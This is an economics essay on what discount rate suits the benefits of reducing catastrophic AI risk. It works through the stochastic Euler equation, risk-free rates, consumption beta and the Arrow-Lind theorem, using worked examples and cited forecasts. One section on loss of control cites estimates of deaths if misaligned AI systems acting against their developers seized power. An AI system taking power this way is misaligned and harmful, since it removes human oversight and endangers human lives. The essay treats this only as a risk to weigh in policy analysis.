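# Discounting the benefits of reducing catastrophic AI risk

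## The question and the argument for a low rate

Discounting means marking down future benefits and costs so that a planner can compare them with money spent today. Governments do it when they appraise dams, vaccines and regulations, and economists have argued for decades about the right rate for projects with distant benefits, such as slowing climate change. The same question arises for spending on AI safety, which covers research, testing and regulation meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, because the money is spent now and the benefit of avoiding a disaster comes later. One argument from financial economics is that planners should discount this benefit very little, perhaps by 1 percent a year.

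Suppose a government can spend $1 billion this year on a program that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe ten years from now by one in ten thousand. The catastrophe would destroy $15 trillion worth of goods and services, after which society would recover. Multiplying the loss by the change in its probability gives an expected benefit of $1.5 billion, ten years from now. Whether that justifies spending $1 billion today depends on the discount rate. These figures are invented, but Jones (2025) models a similar choice in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, where a person gives up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away. That risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. The example here uses a recoverable loss for now because extinction has no obvious dollar value.

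### Present value and the parts of a discount rate

The present value of a future benefit is the sum today that is worth as much as the benefit later. The discount rate is the percentage by which a planner reduces the benefit's value for each year of delay. In an example at 7 percent, OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a guide from the office that reviews US federal regulations, counts an ongoing cost of $200 million as $187 million if it begins one year later, $175 million if two years later and $163 million if three. Benefits are discounted in the same way. Economists often compound continuously, so that a benefit B arriving in t years, at a rate r, has a present value of B × e^(−rt). With that formula, the $1.5 billion is worth about $745 million today at 7 percent, and the government should turn the program down. At 1 percent it is worth $1.36 billion, and the program is worth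 funding. The break-even rate is about 4 percent.

Official discount rates fall on both sides of that threshold. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) recounts how the US government drafted new guidance for regulatory analysis in 2023 with a default rate of 1.7 percent, adopted a final version, and then rescinded it in January 2025. That restored the 2003 guidance, which has a default of 7 percent and some room for lower rates. The British government uses 3.5 percent. A British official would narrowly approve the program, at a present value of $1.06 billion, while an American official using the 7 percent default would reject it.

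The British figure is useful because it can be broken down into 1.5 percentage points for pure time preference and 2 for economic growth. Pure time preference (ρ) is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing itself, as opposed to future money. Jones, for example, gives each year's wellbeing 99 percent of the weight of the previous year's, which is a ρ of about 1 percent.

The growth part rests on the idea that an extra dollar does less good for richer people. Consumption is whatever people use for their own benefit, such as food, housing and medical care. Marginal utility, written u'(c), is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. It falls as consumption rises, so a hundred dollars adds more wellbeing to a poor household than to a wealthy one. If people will be richer in ten years, an extra dollar then will add less wellbeing than a dollar adds now. That is a reason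 to discount the future dollar even for someone who cares about the future as much as the present. The British formula multiplies expected growth of 2 percent a year by 1.0, which represents how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

That number is also called risk aversion (γ). When γ is constant, marginal utility is u'(c) = c^(−γ), so with a γ of 2, the value Jones uses, doubling someone's consumption cuts their marginal utility to a quarter. The number is called risk aversion because it also determines how much a person would give up to avoid a gamble. Suppose a coin toss will either raise a person's consumption by half or cut it by half. Their consumption stays the same on average, but the loss would hurt much more than the gain would please, so a person with a γ of 2 would accept a guaranteed cut of one quarter to avoid the toss.

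Economists in this literature usually assign γ and consumption to a representative agent, one imagined person whose consumption and preferences stand for the whole society's. Jones does this, as does Weitzman (2012) in *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates*. It makes the mathematics tractable, but it is a drastic simplification when a disaster may kill some people and spare others.

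### How much the rate matters

Weitzman's paper on climate change sets out the two rates that bound most of the dispute. One is the risk-free rate, the discount rate for a payoff that is the same in every future state of the world. Weitzman puts it at 1 percent a year, the average return on short-term US Treasury bills after inflation. The other is the average return on shares, about 7 percent. Shares pay more because they offer poor protection against hard times. They do well when the economy does well and lose value when their owners are already short of money.

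The gap of six percentage points compounds. For a benefit of $1 billion:

| Years until the benefit | Present value at 1% | Present value at 7% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 million | $497 million | 1.8 |
| 30 | $741 million | $122 million | 6 |
| 150 | $223 million | $27,500 | 8,100 |

The choice of discount rate can lead to almost any conclusion over 150 years, a normal horizon in climate economics, but over ten years it changes the present value of a benefit by a factor of less than two. That can still decide whether a program near the margin, like the one above, is worthwhile, but it cannot make a trivial benefit overwhelming.

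The timing of the AI risk therefore matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, the median expert puts the probability at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. The experts also gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They gave even odds that such a disaster, if it ever happens, would happen by 2035.

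Ten years is therefore a reasonable horizon for the smaller disasters but rather short for the large ones. Read as a single forecast, the rapid-progress figures place nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2030 and half of it after 2050. Seen from 2026, a benefit's present value at the lower of Weitzman's two rates is about 1.3 times its value at the higher rate if it arrives in 2030, about 4 times if it arrives in 2050 and about 85 times if it arrives in 2100. Forecasts of when the technology will arrive also suggest a long horizon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, in 2050 if it comes at all, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The discount rate matters more to someone who holds that view than to someone who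 expects the danger within five years. For the second person, the probability is by far the bigger unknown, because the experts' figure for 2030 changes about twelvefold between slow and rapid progress, while the choice of rate changes the present value by less than a third.

### Recoverable catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

"AI catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ in who is left to consume anything afterwards, and this difference matters a great deal for discounting.

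A recoverable catastrophe lowers consumption but leaves survivors, for whom an extra unit of consumption would be worth more than before. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, for example, more than seven billion people would remain. After extinction, there would be no one to consume anything. The institute's threshold of a tenth of the population covers both cases, which is one reason to be careful about using its percentages in a formula.

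A catastrophe could also be a permanent loss of control with people still alive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people cede control passively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar definition, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It says that experts disagree widely about how likely this is and whether it could end in the marginalization or extinction of humanity.

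Writers on AI risk often merge these last two outcomes. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) combine human extinction and permanent disempowerment into one probability of "doom", for which they find expert guesses from 0 to almost 100 percent. Merging them is harmless for some purposes, since both are irreversible and most people would pay a lot to avoid either. But the difference matters for discounting, because people who have lost control of their future still have consumption, possibly very little and conceivably a great deal, and therefore a marginal utility, while the dead have neither. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives explicitly speculative estimates of how many people would survive if misaligned AI systems (systems acting egregiously against their developers' intentions) seized power. It puts the chance of literal extinction at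 around 25 percent, which leaves a chance of around 75 percent that some people survive, and it expects about half of the people now living to die.

The choice of discount rate also matters more when a loss is permanent. Suppose a loss of control in ten years' time would reduce people's consumption by a fixed amount every year from then on. The present value of preventing it is about 13 times larger at 1 percent than at 7 percent, even though the event is only a decade away. The factor of 1.8 applies to a loss confined to the tenth year.

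### The four premises

The argument for a low rate applies standard asset pricing, the branch of economics that explains why some investments have to offer higher returns than others, to the benefits of AI safety. It seems to have no single author, and its parts are more familiar than the whole. Its main tool is the stochastic Euler equation, the condition that an optimally chosen small investment costs as much wellbeing today as it is expected to return later, over all possible futures. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

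1. The right discount rate for a payoff uncorrelated with marginal utility is the risk-free rate.
2. The benefits of reducing AI risk are uncorrelated with marginal utility.
3. Those benefits are payoffs that economists can price with the stochastic Euler equation.
4. The risk-free rate is low.

If all four hold, the right discount rate for the benefits of reducing AI risk is low.

The rule about uncorrelated payoffs is the best established part of the argument. Suppose an investment pays $200 or nothing, with even chances, and the earlier coin toss leaves society with either 50 percent more consumption or 50 percent less. If the investment pays only when society turns out rich, an agent with a γ of 2 values it the same as a certain $20 on the same date, because the money arrives when it is least useful. If it pays only when society turns out poor, it is worth as much as a certain $180. If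 the payoff depends on an unrelated coin toss, the investment is worth its average payoff, $100, because the money is no more likely to arrive in bad times than in good ones. The agent therefore discounts that average as if it were safe, even though the payoff is uncertain. Weitzman reports "some consensus" on a rate of about 1 percent for public investments whose payoffs are essentially independent of the economy, and about 7 percent for those whose payoffs rise and fall in proportion to it.

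AI safety belongs at the independent end only if the size of its payoff is unrelated to how rich or poor people are. That is not obvious, because a safety program pays off by preventing a collapse in consumption. The argument for independence is that whether a future system escapes human control depends on technical facts about how engineers train and supervise it, and hardly at all on how well the economy has been doing. But this argument concerns the cause of the catastrophe, while the rule concerns the payoff. Weitzman classes climate mitigation as a "tail-hedged" investment, one expected to pay off in catastrophic futures, and spending on AI safety looks at least superficially similar.

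The premise about what the Euler equation can price is easy to overlook because it rarely needs stating. In most applications, an investment returns some consumption and somebody is there to enjoy it. The $15 trillion example meets that condition by construction. Extinction does not obviously meet it, and Jones notably treats the benefit of preventing extinction as the wellbeing of a whole remaining lifetime rather than as a delivery of goods.

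Weitzman's risk-free rate of 1 percent is a historical average for one kind of American government debt, and other estimates from the historical record are higher. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft of the US guidance for the government, thought even its 1.7 percent rate was too low, partly because the Treasury yields behind it came from years when monetary policy deliberately held interest rates down. Cordes suggested a default of about 3 percent, with a lower value of 2 percent and an upper value of 4 or 5 percent. The billion-dollar program still passes at 3 percent, with a present value of $1.11 billion, but fails at 5 percent.

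## The stochastic Euler equation and the discount rate it gives

The rule that uncorrelated payoffs are discounted at the risk-free rate follows from a condition on how much a sensible person saves. In *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of a textbook on asset pricing, Cochrane derives that condition from one person's choice of how much of an asset to buy. The algebra is short and gives "uncorrelated" a more exact meaning than it has in ordinary use.

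### The price of an uncertain payoff

Suppose a person consumes c_0 today and will consume c_t in t years. Nobody knows c_t yet, because it depends on which of several possible futures, or states, comes about. An asset costs p today and pays x in t years, both measured in units of consumption, and x may also differ from state to state. If the person buys a quantity q of the asset, consumption falls to c_0 − pq today and rises to c_t + xq later. Expected wellbeing over the two dates is then

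u(c_0 − pq) + e^(−ρt) E[u(c_t + xq)]

where E stands for the average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

Now let the person buy slightly more. Each extra unit of the asset takes away p units of consumption today, and each of those was worth u'(c_0) in wellbeing, so the marginal cost is p × u'(c_0). Later the extra unit brings in x units of consumption, worth u'(c_t) each. The expected marginal benefit, marked down for pure time preference, is e^(−ρt) E[u'(c_t) x]. As long as the benefit exceeds the cost the person should keep buying, and if it falls short they should sell. At the best quantity the two are equal:

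p × u'(c_0) = e^(−ρt) E[u'(c_t) x]

This is the stochastic Euler equation. Dividing both sides by u'(c_0) turns it into a formula for the price:

p = E[Mx], where M = e^(−ρt) u'(c_t) / u'(c_0)

Economists call M the stochastic discount factor. It is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, before weighting by the state's probability. When γ is 2, M is a little under 4 if people in that state consume half as much as they do now, and a little under a quarter if they consume twice as much.

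Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, used the name "stochastic Euler equation" for a version that prices every asset in an economy at once. The economy in Lucas's model has a single good and a fixed set of productive units whose output fluctuates. One consumer acts as a "stand in" for a large number of identical ones. The good is perishable, so people consume all of it, and somebody has to own every share in the productive units. Share prices must therefore settle where the stand-in consumer wants neither to buy nor to sell. The payoff x in this model is a share's next dividend plus its resale price. Lucas credited Stephen LeRoy with reaching the same economic conclusions earlier. The derivation also requires consumption in the next period to be positive, which hardly matters for pricing shares but matters a great deal for extinction.

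Nobody trades shares in an AI safety program, so it has no market price. The equation can still test whether the program is worth funding, because E[Mx] is the most that society should pay today for a small project with payoff x. *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (Gluzberg and Katz, 2018) derives the public version by letting a government cut consumption briefly to pay for a project, then finding the cost at which total wellbeing neither rises nor falls. It assumes that the investment is small relative to GDP. The derivation needs this assumption because M depends on consumption, so a project large enough to change consumption noticeably would also change the M used to value it.

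Cochrane points out that the equation applies to each individual investor and each asset that the investor can buy, whatever the probability distribution of returns. It is usually presented with a representative agent, but economists need that simplification only when they put national consumption figures into the formula. A government has to use those figures, so in practice the simplification is hard to avoid.

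### The risk-free rate and the correction for risk

Covariance measures whether two uncertain quantities tend to be high in the same states. By definition, cov(M, x) = E[Mx] − E[M]E[x]. Moving the last term across gives the price as a sum of two parts:

p = E[M]E[x] + cov(M, x)

A completely safe asset pays one unit in every state. Its payoff does not vary, so its covariance with anything is zero and its price is just E[M]. But the price of a safe unit is also, by definition, e^(−rt), where r is the risk-free rate. So E[M] = e^(−rt), and

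p = e^(−rt) E[x] + cov(M, x)

If the covariance is zero, the last term disappears and the price is the expected payoff discounted at the risk-free rate. This proves the first premise of the argument for a low rate. Today's marginal utility and the factor for pure time preference are known constants, so zero covariance with M is the same as zero covariance with future marginal utility.

The proof holds for any γ, any shape of the utility function, and any volatility of the payoff. Cochrane explains that volatility alone doesn't matter because people dislike swings in their total consumption, and don't care about swings in one asset for their own sake. Adding a quantity q of the asset changes the variance of consumption by 2q × cov(c, x) + q² × var(x). Halving q halves the covariance term but cuts the variance term to a quarter, so only the covariance matters for a small enough holding.

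When the covariance is positive, the asset pays most in states where people are poor, and it is worth more than its expected payoff discounted at the risk-free rate. For example, people insure their houses, although they lose money on average, because the insurance pays out when a fire has made them poorer. The economist Christian Gollier discusses two public projects in *The social cost of ignoring risk* (2024), an explainer from the Toulouse School of Economics. A new hospital is most useful in a health crisis, when the economy is also weak, so its discount rate should be below the interest rate. A railway produces most of its benefits in booms, so its discount rate should be above the interest rate.

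Marginal utility is hard to observe, so economists usually work with consumption. Breeden (1979), in *An Intertemporal Asset Pricing Model with Stochastic Consumption and Investment Opportunities*, showed that an asset's expected return exceeds the risk-free rate in proportion to its consumption beta. This is the covariance of the asset's return with the growth of consumption, divided by the variance of that growth. For a public project, the beta is the percentage by which its net benefit changes when consumption changes by 1 percent. The discount rate is then

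risk-free rate + beta × risk premium

Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, reports that France is the only country that requires its officials to adjust for risk in this way. The French rules set a risk-free rate of 1.2 percent and a premium of 2 percent for shorter horizons. A project whose benefits rise and fall in proportion to consumption has a beta of one and is discounted at 3.2 percent, while a project with a beta of zero is discounted at 1.2 percent. Under the same formula, a beta of minus one would give a rate of −0.8 percent. A beta can be positive even for a project that sounds like insurance, such as climate mitigation. Gollier reports that the beta of climate damages is close to one in William Nordhaus's DICE model, a standard model of the climate and the economy, because a more prosperous future has more to lose.

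Breeden also deliberately used consumption rather than wealth. In one example, people can either eat wheat or invest it. Those with 231 bushels and a 20 percent return eat 105 bushels, while those with 220 bushels and no return eat 110. The wealthier group consumes less, so it gets more utility from an extra bushel. Similarly, soaring share prices in an AI boom would not prove that marginal utility had fallen, since people might be consuming less so they can invest.

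The size of the risk premium is much less settled than the rule for uncorrelated payoffs. In the half century of American data that Cochrane describes, shares returned about 9 percent a year after inflation and treasury bills about 1 percent, while consumption growth had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point. The model can explain that gap only if investors have a γ of about 50, or about 250 after allowing for the weak correlation between shares and consumption. Either people are far more averse to risk than economists believe, or the returns were partly luck, or something is wrong with the model. This casts doubt on precise discount rates for correlated payoffs, but much less on the rule for uncorrelated ones, which also holds with other utility functions.

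### An AI boom and a recoverable catastrophe

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the rates can be. The horizon is ten years, pure time preference is 1 percent a year, γ is 2 and consumption today is 1. There are three possible states: consumption grows to 1.2 in the ordinary state, triples in the AI boom and falls to 0.6 in the recoverable catastrophe.

| State | Probability | Consumption | Marginal utility | M |
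|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 1.2 | 0.694 | 0.628 |
| AI boom | 10% | 3.0 | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 2% | 0.6 | 2.778 | 2.513 |

Marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption squared, and M is marginal utility multiplied by e^(−0.1) (0.905). The probability-weighted average of M is 0.613. A guaranteed $100 in ten years is therefore worth $61.33 today, and the risk-free rate is −ln(0.613)/10, or 4.9 percent a year.

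An asset that pays $1 only in the boom is worth 10 percent × $0.101 today. Its expected payoff is $0.10, so each expected dollar is worth about 10 cents today, and the discount rate is −ln(0.101)/10, or 23 percent. For an asset that pays only in the catastrophe, each expected dollar is worth $2.51 today, so the discount rate is −9.2 percent. The negative rate means that people would pay $251 now for a 2 percent chance of receiving $5,000 when they most need it.

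| Payoff in ten years | Value today of $100 in expected payoff | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every state | $61 | 4.9% |
| Settled by an unrelated coin toss | $61 | 4.9% |
| Proportional to consumption | $53 | 6.4% |
| Only in the AI boom | $10 | 23.0% |
| Only in the recoverable catastrophe | $251 | −9.2% |

The extreme rates are easy to check because the discount rate for a payoff that arrives in only one state is ρ plus γ times the yearly growth of consumption in that state. If consumption triples in ten years, it grows 11 percent a year, and the rate is 1 + 2 × 11 = 23 percent. If it falls to 0.6 of its starting level, it grows −5.1 percent a year, and the rate is 1 − 2 × 5.1 = −9.2 percent. To find the risk-free rate, the equation averages values across the three states and then converts the result to a rate, so states with a high M get more weight than their probabilities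 alone would give them. Averaging the three states' rates would instead give 6.2 percent.

The rate for uncorrelated payoffs here is 4.9 percent, almost five times Weitzman's 1 percent and well above the 3 percent that Cordes suggested as a default for American regulators. A planner who believed in these three states and accepted that the benefits of AI safety are uncorrelated with marginal utility would value the program's expected benefit of $1.5 billion at $920 million. The program costs $1 billion, so the planner would turn it down.

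As in the British formula, most of the rate comes from expected growth, and the risk of a catastrophe lowers it somewhat. If we moved the catastrophe's 2 percent probability to the ordinary state, the risk-free rate would be 5.5 percent.

These rates all depend on γ. With a γ of 1, the value in the British guidance, the risk-free rate falls to 3.2 percent and the rate for the boom falls to 12 percent, while the rate for the catastrophe rises to −4.1 percent, so their order stays the same. The example also assumes the catastrophe is recoverable, since extinction would leave no marginal utility to enter in the table.

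### What "uncorrelated" has to mean

The proof requires zero covariance between the payoff and marginal utility. If the payoff is statistically independent of consumption, it is also independent of marginal utility, which is a function of consumption, so the covariance is zero and the result holds for any γ.

The proof needs only zero covariance between the payoff and marginal utility, which is a weaker condition than independence. In the three-state example, an asset that pays $63 in the boom, $85 in the catastrophe and nothing in the ordinary state has a payoff that depends entirely on the state of the economy. But with a γ of 2, the payoff's high value in the catastrophe and low value in the boom cancel exactly, so its covariance with marginal utility is zero and the right rate is 4.9 percent. This is a coincidence, and with a different γ the covariance would not be zero. In practice,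 independence is the only condition that a planner could defend without knowing everybody's marginal utility.

Zero correlation with consumption, by contrast, is not enough to justify the risk-free rate. Suppose the asset pays $80 in the boom, $850 in the catastrophe, and again nothing in the ordinary state. Its expected payoff is $25 and average consumption is 1.368. The average of the payoff times consumption is 34.2, which equals 25 × 1.368, so the two are uncorrelated. Discounting at the risk-free rate would value the asset at $15.33. The Euler equation gives $43.53, nearly three times as much, and a discount rate of −5.5 percent.

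The error arises because correlation measures how well a straight line fits, while marginal utility follows a curve. Moving from the ordinary state to the catastrophe raises marginal utility by about 2.1. Moving to the boom lowers it by less than 0.6, although the change in consumption is three times as large. The payoff in the boom can therefore offset the catastrophe payoff's effect on the correlation without coming close to offsetting its effect on wellbeing.

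Consumption beta has the same weakness, since it is also calculated from a covariance with consumption. Breeden warned that the relation between beta and return holds at each instant but not necessarily over longer periods. Breeden's model also assumes that consumption and asset prices move without jumps, and an AI catastrophe might well cause one. Earlier work by Breeden and Robert Litzenberger had extended the relation to longer periods, but only where everyone has the same constant γ and consumption is lognormally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

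Cochrane likewise obtains the beta formula as an approximation, by treating the discount factor as a straight line in consumption growth. The approximation works for the small changes of a normal year but fails badly in the three-state example. The straight line that touches the marginal utility curve at today's consumption gives a marginal utility of 1.8 in the catastrophe, instead of the true 2.78. In the boom it gives −3, which would mean that an extra dollar made people worse off. We could therefore learn little about the right discount rate for a benefit across a boom and a collapse from evidence that its beta was zero in ordinary years.

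### The Arrow-Lind theorem

Public finance has an older argument for using the risk-free rate, which relies on the number of taxpayers. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind took up a dispute about whether governments should discount risky projects as private investors do. Their paper, reprinted in *Risk and uncertainty* (Layard and Glaister 2009), begins with Jack Hirshleifer's view that governments should, because a more lenient standard would draw money away from private investments with higher returns. Others thought that governments could cope with risk better than private investors can. Arrow and Lind supported that view with a theorem. They concluded that when the public bears the risk of an investment, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*).

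Suppose a project will return either $1 million more or $1 million less than expected, with even chances, and each taxpayer consumes $50,000 and has a γ of 2. If 100 taxpayers share the result, each will get $10,000 more or less than expected and would give up $2,000 to avoid that risk, so its total cost is $200,000. If 10,000 taxpayers share it, each would give up 20 cents, or $2,000 in total. With a million taxpayers, the total is $20. The total falls because one project's risk is spread over more people, as Arrow and Lind stressed, and the government does not need to own many projects whose risks offset each other.

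In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees give a short proof that shows how close the theorem is to the Euler equation. Let R be the project's total net return, shared equally among n people. Each person gains if E[u(c + R/n) − u(c)] is positive. When n is very large, the share R/n is tiny and the gain is approximately E[u'(c)R]/n. If R is independent of the person's consumption, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, E[u'(c)] × E[R], as it does for an asset with zero covariance. Marginal utility is always positive, so the person gains exactly when the expected return is positive.

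Independence therefore matters as much as the number of taxpayers, and Arrow and Lind knew it. Gollier quotes their condition that a project's returns be "independent of other components of national income". Suppose the condition fails because taxpayers will consume either $55,000 or $45,000, and the project does well exactly when they consume $55,000. As the number of taxpayers grows, the cost of the risk falls toward about $198,000 but never below it. If the project instead does well when they consume $45,000, it is worth $198,000 more than its expected return. Magill (1984) proves more generally that, with many people, a project is worth less than its expected value if nearly everyone's income depends positively on its return, more if the dependence is negative, and exactly its expected value if the two are independent.

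Many officials and economists nevertheless took the theorem to justify discounting every public project at the risk-free rate. Baumstark and Gollier say this is right only for projects whose benefits are independent of the economy's overall risk and spread over a large population. Most public projects yield more when the economy does better, so using the risk-free rate for all of them makes too many look worthwhile. Gollier estimates the resulting loss with a model that allows for rare economic disasters. The loss would be equivalent to about 15 percent of global wealth if everyone discounted at the average cost of capital, and 45 percent if everyone used the risk-free rate and the government rationed funds among the many projects that looked worthwhile. These figures depend heavily on the model.

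There is still a practical case for a single rate. Norway used project-specific rates of 3.5 to 8 percent from 1997 until 2012, when an official report recommended a uniform 4 percent, partly because interested parties could choose the risk assumptions that suited them. Supporters of AI safety spending would be tempted to do the same, since nobody can measure that spending's beta from past catastrophes.

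Foldes and Rees raise another difficulty, which is that the theorem assumes each person's share of a project shrinks as the population grows. This is true of a toll bridge whose profits go to taxpayers, but not of public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Protection from an AI catastrophe is largely a public good. A larger population would reduce each person's share of the cost of a safety program, but not their stake in avoiding the disaster.

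## Whether the benefits of reducing AI risk are uncorrelated with consumption

Even if the causes of an AI catastrophe are unrelated to the economy, the consumption that a safety program saves can still depend on how rich people are. For a recoverable catastrophe, two effects move the discount rate in opposite directions.

### Poverty after the disaster, wealth before it

A program that prevents or softens a catastrophe provides its benefits when people would otherwise be poorer. Like house insurance, it would therefore have a negative beta and a discount rate below the risk-free rate.

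The other force is AI's effect on the economy before a catastrophe. The systems most able to cause a catastrophe are probably also the most able to raise output, so catastrophes may be more common in worlds that AI has made rich. A richer economy also has more to lose. A cyberattack that stops a tenth of production prevents more output if production has tripled. If so, a safety program saves the most consumption in the worlds where people need it least, which gives its benefits a positive beta and a discount rate above the risk-free rate.

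Forecasts support the idea that AI risk and wealth rise together. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think an AI catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. They also expect Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow. Economists surveyed for the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) expect the US economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year if progress is rapid, against 2.5 percent when the survey specifies no scenario. By 2050 the difference would make the economy 25 percent larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Growiec and Prettner assume a similar link in one of their scenarios, where the risk of extinction rises with consumption per head.

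Averages can mislead when only some groups lose. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models AI shares as insurance. In its model, total consumption rises by 50 percent while household consumption falls by 25 percent.

### An independent catastrophe with a dependent payoff

A variation on the earlier three-state example shows both forces. The horizon is still ten years, ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and consumption today is 1. Consumption in ten years will be 1.2 in an ordinary world or 3 in an AI boom, with equal chances. A catastrophe then strikes with a probability of 2 percent in either world, so its occurrence is independent of the economy. It destroys a fixed share of consumption, like the disasters that Robert Barro added to models of asset prices. A small project restores a thousandth of whatever the catastrophe destroys.

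| World | Share lost | Amount lost | Consumption left | Marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.12 | 1.08 | 0.857 |
| AI boom | 10% | 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.137 |
| Ordinary | 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 4.340 |
| AI boom | 60% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.694 |

When the catastrophe destroys 10 percent, the project pays two and a half times as much in the boom as in the ordinary world, but a unit of consumption is worth only about a sixth as much there. If we weight marginal utility by the project's payoff, the average is 0.343. The average over all states, including the 98 percent without a catastrophe, is 0.405. The project therefore tends to deliver consumption when people need it less than usual. Its discount rate is 11.7 percent, against a risk-free rate of 10.0 percent. (The risk-free rate is this high because consumption has an even chance of tripling.)

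When the catastrophe destroys 60 percent, even people in the boom have only 1.2, the ordinary level. The payoff-weighted average of marginal utility is 1.736, almost four times the overall average of 0.445. The project's discount rate falls to −4.5 percent, while the risk-free rate is 9.1 percent. An expected dollar from the project is worth $1.57 today, compared with 31 cents when the loss is 10 percent.

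The catastrophe is equally independent in both cases, but the right rate is above the risk-free rate in one and far below it in the other. The right rate equals the risk-free rate only at a loss of about 17 percent, where the second premise gives the right answer by coincidence.

The high rate for small losses comes entirely from the assumption that the payoff grows with the economy. If the project instead delivered the same quantity of goods after any catastrophe, as a food reserve might, its rate would be 8.0 percent with a 10 percent loss and −8.2 percent with a 60 percent loss, below the risk-free rate in both cases.

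### Preventing a catastrophe instead of softening it

The project in the example limits the damage from a catastrophe, while most AI safety work tries to make one less likely. Sandsmark and Vennemo (2007), in *A portfolio approach to climate investments*, call the first kind of spending self-insurance and the second self-protection, terms they take from earlier work on insurance.

The distinction changes the discount rate because marginal utility falls as people recover. A project that restores a thousandth of the loss leaves people almost as poor as before, so every unit of consumption it delivers is worth a great deal. Preventing the catastrophe restores the whole loss. The first units are worth just as much, but the last are worth less because they go to people who have nearly regained their old consumption. For a 60 percent loss in the ordinary world, marginal utility is 4.34 when none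 of the loss has been restored and 0.69 when all of it has, and it averages 1.74 over the full recovery.

With averages of this kind, the discount rate for a program that slightly lowers the catastrophe's probability is 12.8 percent when the loss is 10 percent, and 4.6 percent when the loss is 60 percent. The second rate is still well below the risk-free rate of 9.1 percent, but it is no longer negative. The loss at which the program's rate equals the risk-free rate rises from 17 percent to about 33 percent.

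All these figures assume that the catastrophe is equally likely in both worlds. Suppose it is five times as likely in the boom, with the overall probability still 2 percent, and that the program removes the same fraction of the risk in each world. The discount rate for prevention rises to 18.6 percent for the smaller loss and 10.5 percent for the larger one, which is 60 percent of consumption. The risk-free rates are then 10.1 and 9.6 percent, so even for the larger loss, the program's rate is slightly above the risk-free rate. If the program instead removed the same number of percentage points of risk in each world, its rates would stay at 12.8 and 4.6 percent.

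A boom that triples consumption in ten years is also far beyond what most economists expect. By the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, rapid AI progress adds one percentage point to annual growth. With a γ of 2, that raises the discount rate for benefits received if progress is rapid by 2 percentage points. A disaster that destroyed a fifth of the larger economy in 2050 would cancel this increase, because it would reduce output to $43.8 trillion, about what economists forecast without specifying a scenario. A larger loss would leave people poorer than that forecast, so preventing the part of the loss beyond a fifth would be worth more than usual.

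But the economists were very unsure about the growth rate. Their 80 percent range for growth in the rapid-progress scenario runs from 1 to 7 percent in 2050. If growth averaged 7 percent for 24 years, the economy would be nearly three times as large as with 2.5 percent growth, and a disaster would have to destroy almost two-thirds of it to cancel the gain. The forecasts also omit the share of consumption that an AI catastrophe would destroy, which matters most for the sign of the beta. The institute defines its large catastrophe by the number of deaths.

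A positive beta is most plausible for smaller disasters. Damage of $100 billion, the institute's threshold for a major harm event, would hardly change average consumption. The insurance force would therefore be negligible, but the link with a richer economy would remain, so discounting at the risk-free rate would overstate the value of preventing such events. For a catastrophe that destroyed half of world consumption, discounting at that rate would probably understate the value of prevention, unless such catastrophes occurred mostly in a very large boom.

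### The climate beta

Climate economists have argued about the same two forces for two decades. Their estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, depend heavily on the discount rate. *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2013) lists estimates from $1 at a discount rate of 7 percent to $266 at 1 percent.

Sandsmark and Vennemo argued for a negative beta. In their model, society can put its savings into a safe asset, ordinary production or climate protection, and the only uncertainty is how much damage a given amount of warming does. If the damage is high, people are poor and climate protection has a high return. They calculated a beta of −0.004 and a required return of 0.97 percent, against a risk-free rate of 1 percent. At 2.5 degrees of warming, the required return fell to 0.78 percent. Nearly all of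 that second reduction came from self-protection. They assumed that a small investment in it could cut expected damage by 10 percent, one of the largest effects they found conceivable. They concluded that society should treat climate protection much like a safe investment, which is close to the second premise about AI safety.

Their sign is negative because climate damage is the only thing in their model that can make people unexpectedly poor, so a program to reduce it necessarily helps most when people are poorer than expected. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) added uncertainty about technological progress. Faster progress makes people richer, but it also raises emissions, which increases the damage avoided by emitting one ton less.

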